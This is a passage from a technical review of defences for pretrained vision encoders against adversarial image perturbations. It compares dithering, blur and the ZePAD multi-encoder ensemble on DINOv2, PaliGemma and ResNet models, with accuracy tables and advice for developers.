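Dithering with three levels per colour turns each value into 0, 0.5 or 1. The program goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounding each value to the nearest level and passing the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. It rounds a value of 0.60 to 0.5 and passes on the remaining 0.10. If an attacker has raised the value to 0.61, the program still rounds it to 0.5 but passes on 0.11. This breaks up the fine pattern of the perturbation and hardly changes the average colour of an area. A blur then smooths away the speckle left by dithering.

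The team tested this on a small frozen DINOv2 with a perturbation budget of 3/255. The two attacks were PGD and SIA, which randomly resizes, rotates and otherwise alters parts of the image while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation still works after such changes. The figures are classification accuracies.

| Treatment of the image | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
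| Blur only | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Dithering to three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |
| Strong noise removal with a diffusion model | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

The blur alone stops nearly all of the PGD perturbations, and dithering adds about ten points against SIA. Together they protect as well as the diffusion model, a generative network that cleans up the image, and they reduce clean accuracy much less. Performance drops more on tasks that need fine detail. On clean images, the segmentation score fell from 79.3% to 72.1% mIoU, and the error in estimated depth rose from 0.55 to 0.68. Larger backbones lost less performance. With dithering alone, the large DINOv2 scored 88.6 mAP in image retrieval on clean images and 88.9 under SIA, compared with 88.9 on clean images without any defence.

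On PaliGemma, the model that combines an image encoder with a language model, dithering and blur together raised accuracy on open-ended questions under SIA from 32.7% to 61.7%. Blur alone reached 61.5%, so dithering added almost nothing. Clean accuracy fell from 77.1% to 66.9%.

Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the dithering. The rounding in dithering has no useful gradient, so this attacker applied it to the image but ignored it when computing the gradient. The strongest such attack lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.6% to 77.3%.

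A better attack may well do more damage. The informed attacker imitated the reduction in colour levels but not the blur, although gradients pass through a blur easily. Some versions of the attack were also clearly weak. When the attacker reduced the colour levels at every step, even the undefended model was still 91.6% accurate, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA. The perturbation budget was also small, less than a third of the 10/255 that Zheng and colleagues allowed.

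### Combining several encoders

Another option is to put more networks beside the public one. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, combine three encoders in a defence called ZePAD. Two are public encoders, pretrained by different methods and then fine-tuned on perturbed images. The developer trains the other on clean local data. Each has its own classification head, and a branch whose highest class probability is $m$ gets a weight proportional to

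$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

A branch with 90% confidence counts about six times as much as one with 50% confidence. This weighting relies on the clean encoder being more confident on ordinary images and the other two being more confident on attacked ones.

The main tests used the AdvEncoder attack with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The attacker knew the public encoder's pretraining method and data. These results are averages over eleven ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, with clean accuracy listed before accuracy under attack.

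| Task | Undefended | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.7% / 14.9% | 93.2% / 73.4% |
| STL10 | 63.7% / 36.0% | 80.6% / 71.0% |
| Traffic signs | 70.1% / 14.2% | 94.3% / 70.1% |
| Animals-10 | 66.0% / 43.0% | 98.0% / 87.1% |

Most of the gain in clean accuracy probably comes from the extra encoder trained on local data, rather than from the defence itself. In one test on Animals-10, removing that encoder lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended model's 85.0%. But the method lowered clean accuracy for six of the eleven encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to STL10, though the average hardly changed.

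The same test suggests that using different encoders provides part of the protection. Combining the three without adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, and adding it raised accuracy to 74.7%. The variety would protect less against an attacker who optimised one perturbation against all three encoders. Under Ban and Dong's first-layer attack, a version of ZePAD built on SimCLR classified 72.1% of attacked STL10 images correctly, compared with 65.5% for Gen-AF, an earlier defence.

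A developer can reuse the tuned encoders on other tasks, with some loss. Encoders tuned on CIFAR-10 gave 73.2% accuracy under attack on STL10 but only 55.0% on traffic signs. Every image has to pass through three encoders, which roughly triples the computation if they are the same size.

### Which defence suits which developer

The best-supported defence for a frozen backbone is to replace it with an adversarially trained one and measure the feature shift on images from the new task. If the shift is close to the backbone's shift on its own training data, a new head trained on clean images may keep much of the robustness. This evidence comes from classifiers. For an object detector, Li and colleagues' results support adversarially training the remaining parts as well, though the developer has to accept lower accuracy on clean images.

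A developer who fine-tunes the backbone has to decide which attacker to defend against. If an attacker might obtain the fine-tuned weights, adversarial fine-tuning from a robust backbone is the safer option, with a backbone learning rate about a tenth of the usual one. If the only realistic threat is a perturbation made on the public network, and there is enough training data, Renofeation gives strong protection and loses little accuracy on most tasks. It also resembles the distillation that removed most backdoors in other tests, though Chin and colleagues did not test it against backdoors.

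A team that cannot retrain anything can only change the input. Blurring is easy to try and takes little compute, and dithering is worth adding if it helps on the team's own task. Both protect reasonably well against faint perturbations from an attacker who doesn't expect them. Before relying on them against an attacker who might, the team should attack the complete system, computing gradients through the blur.
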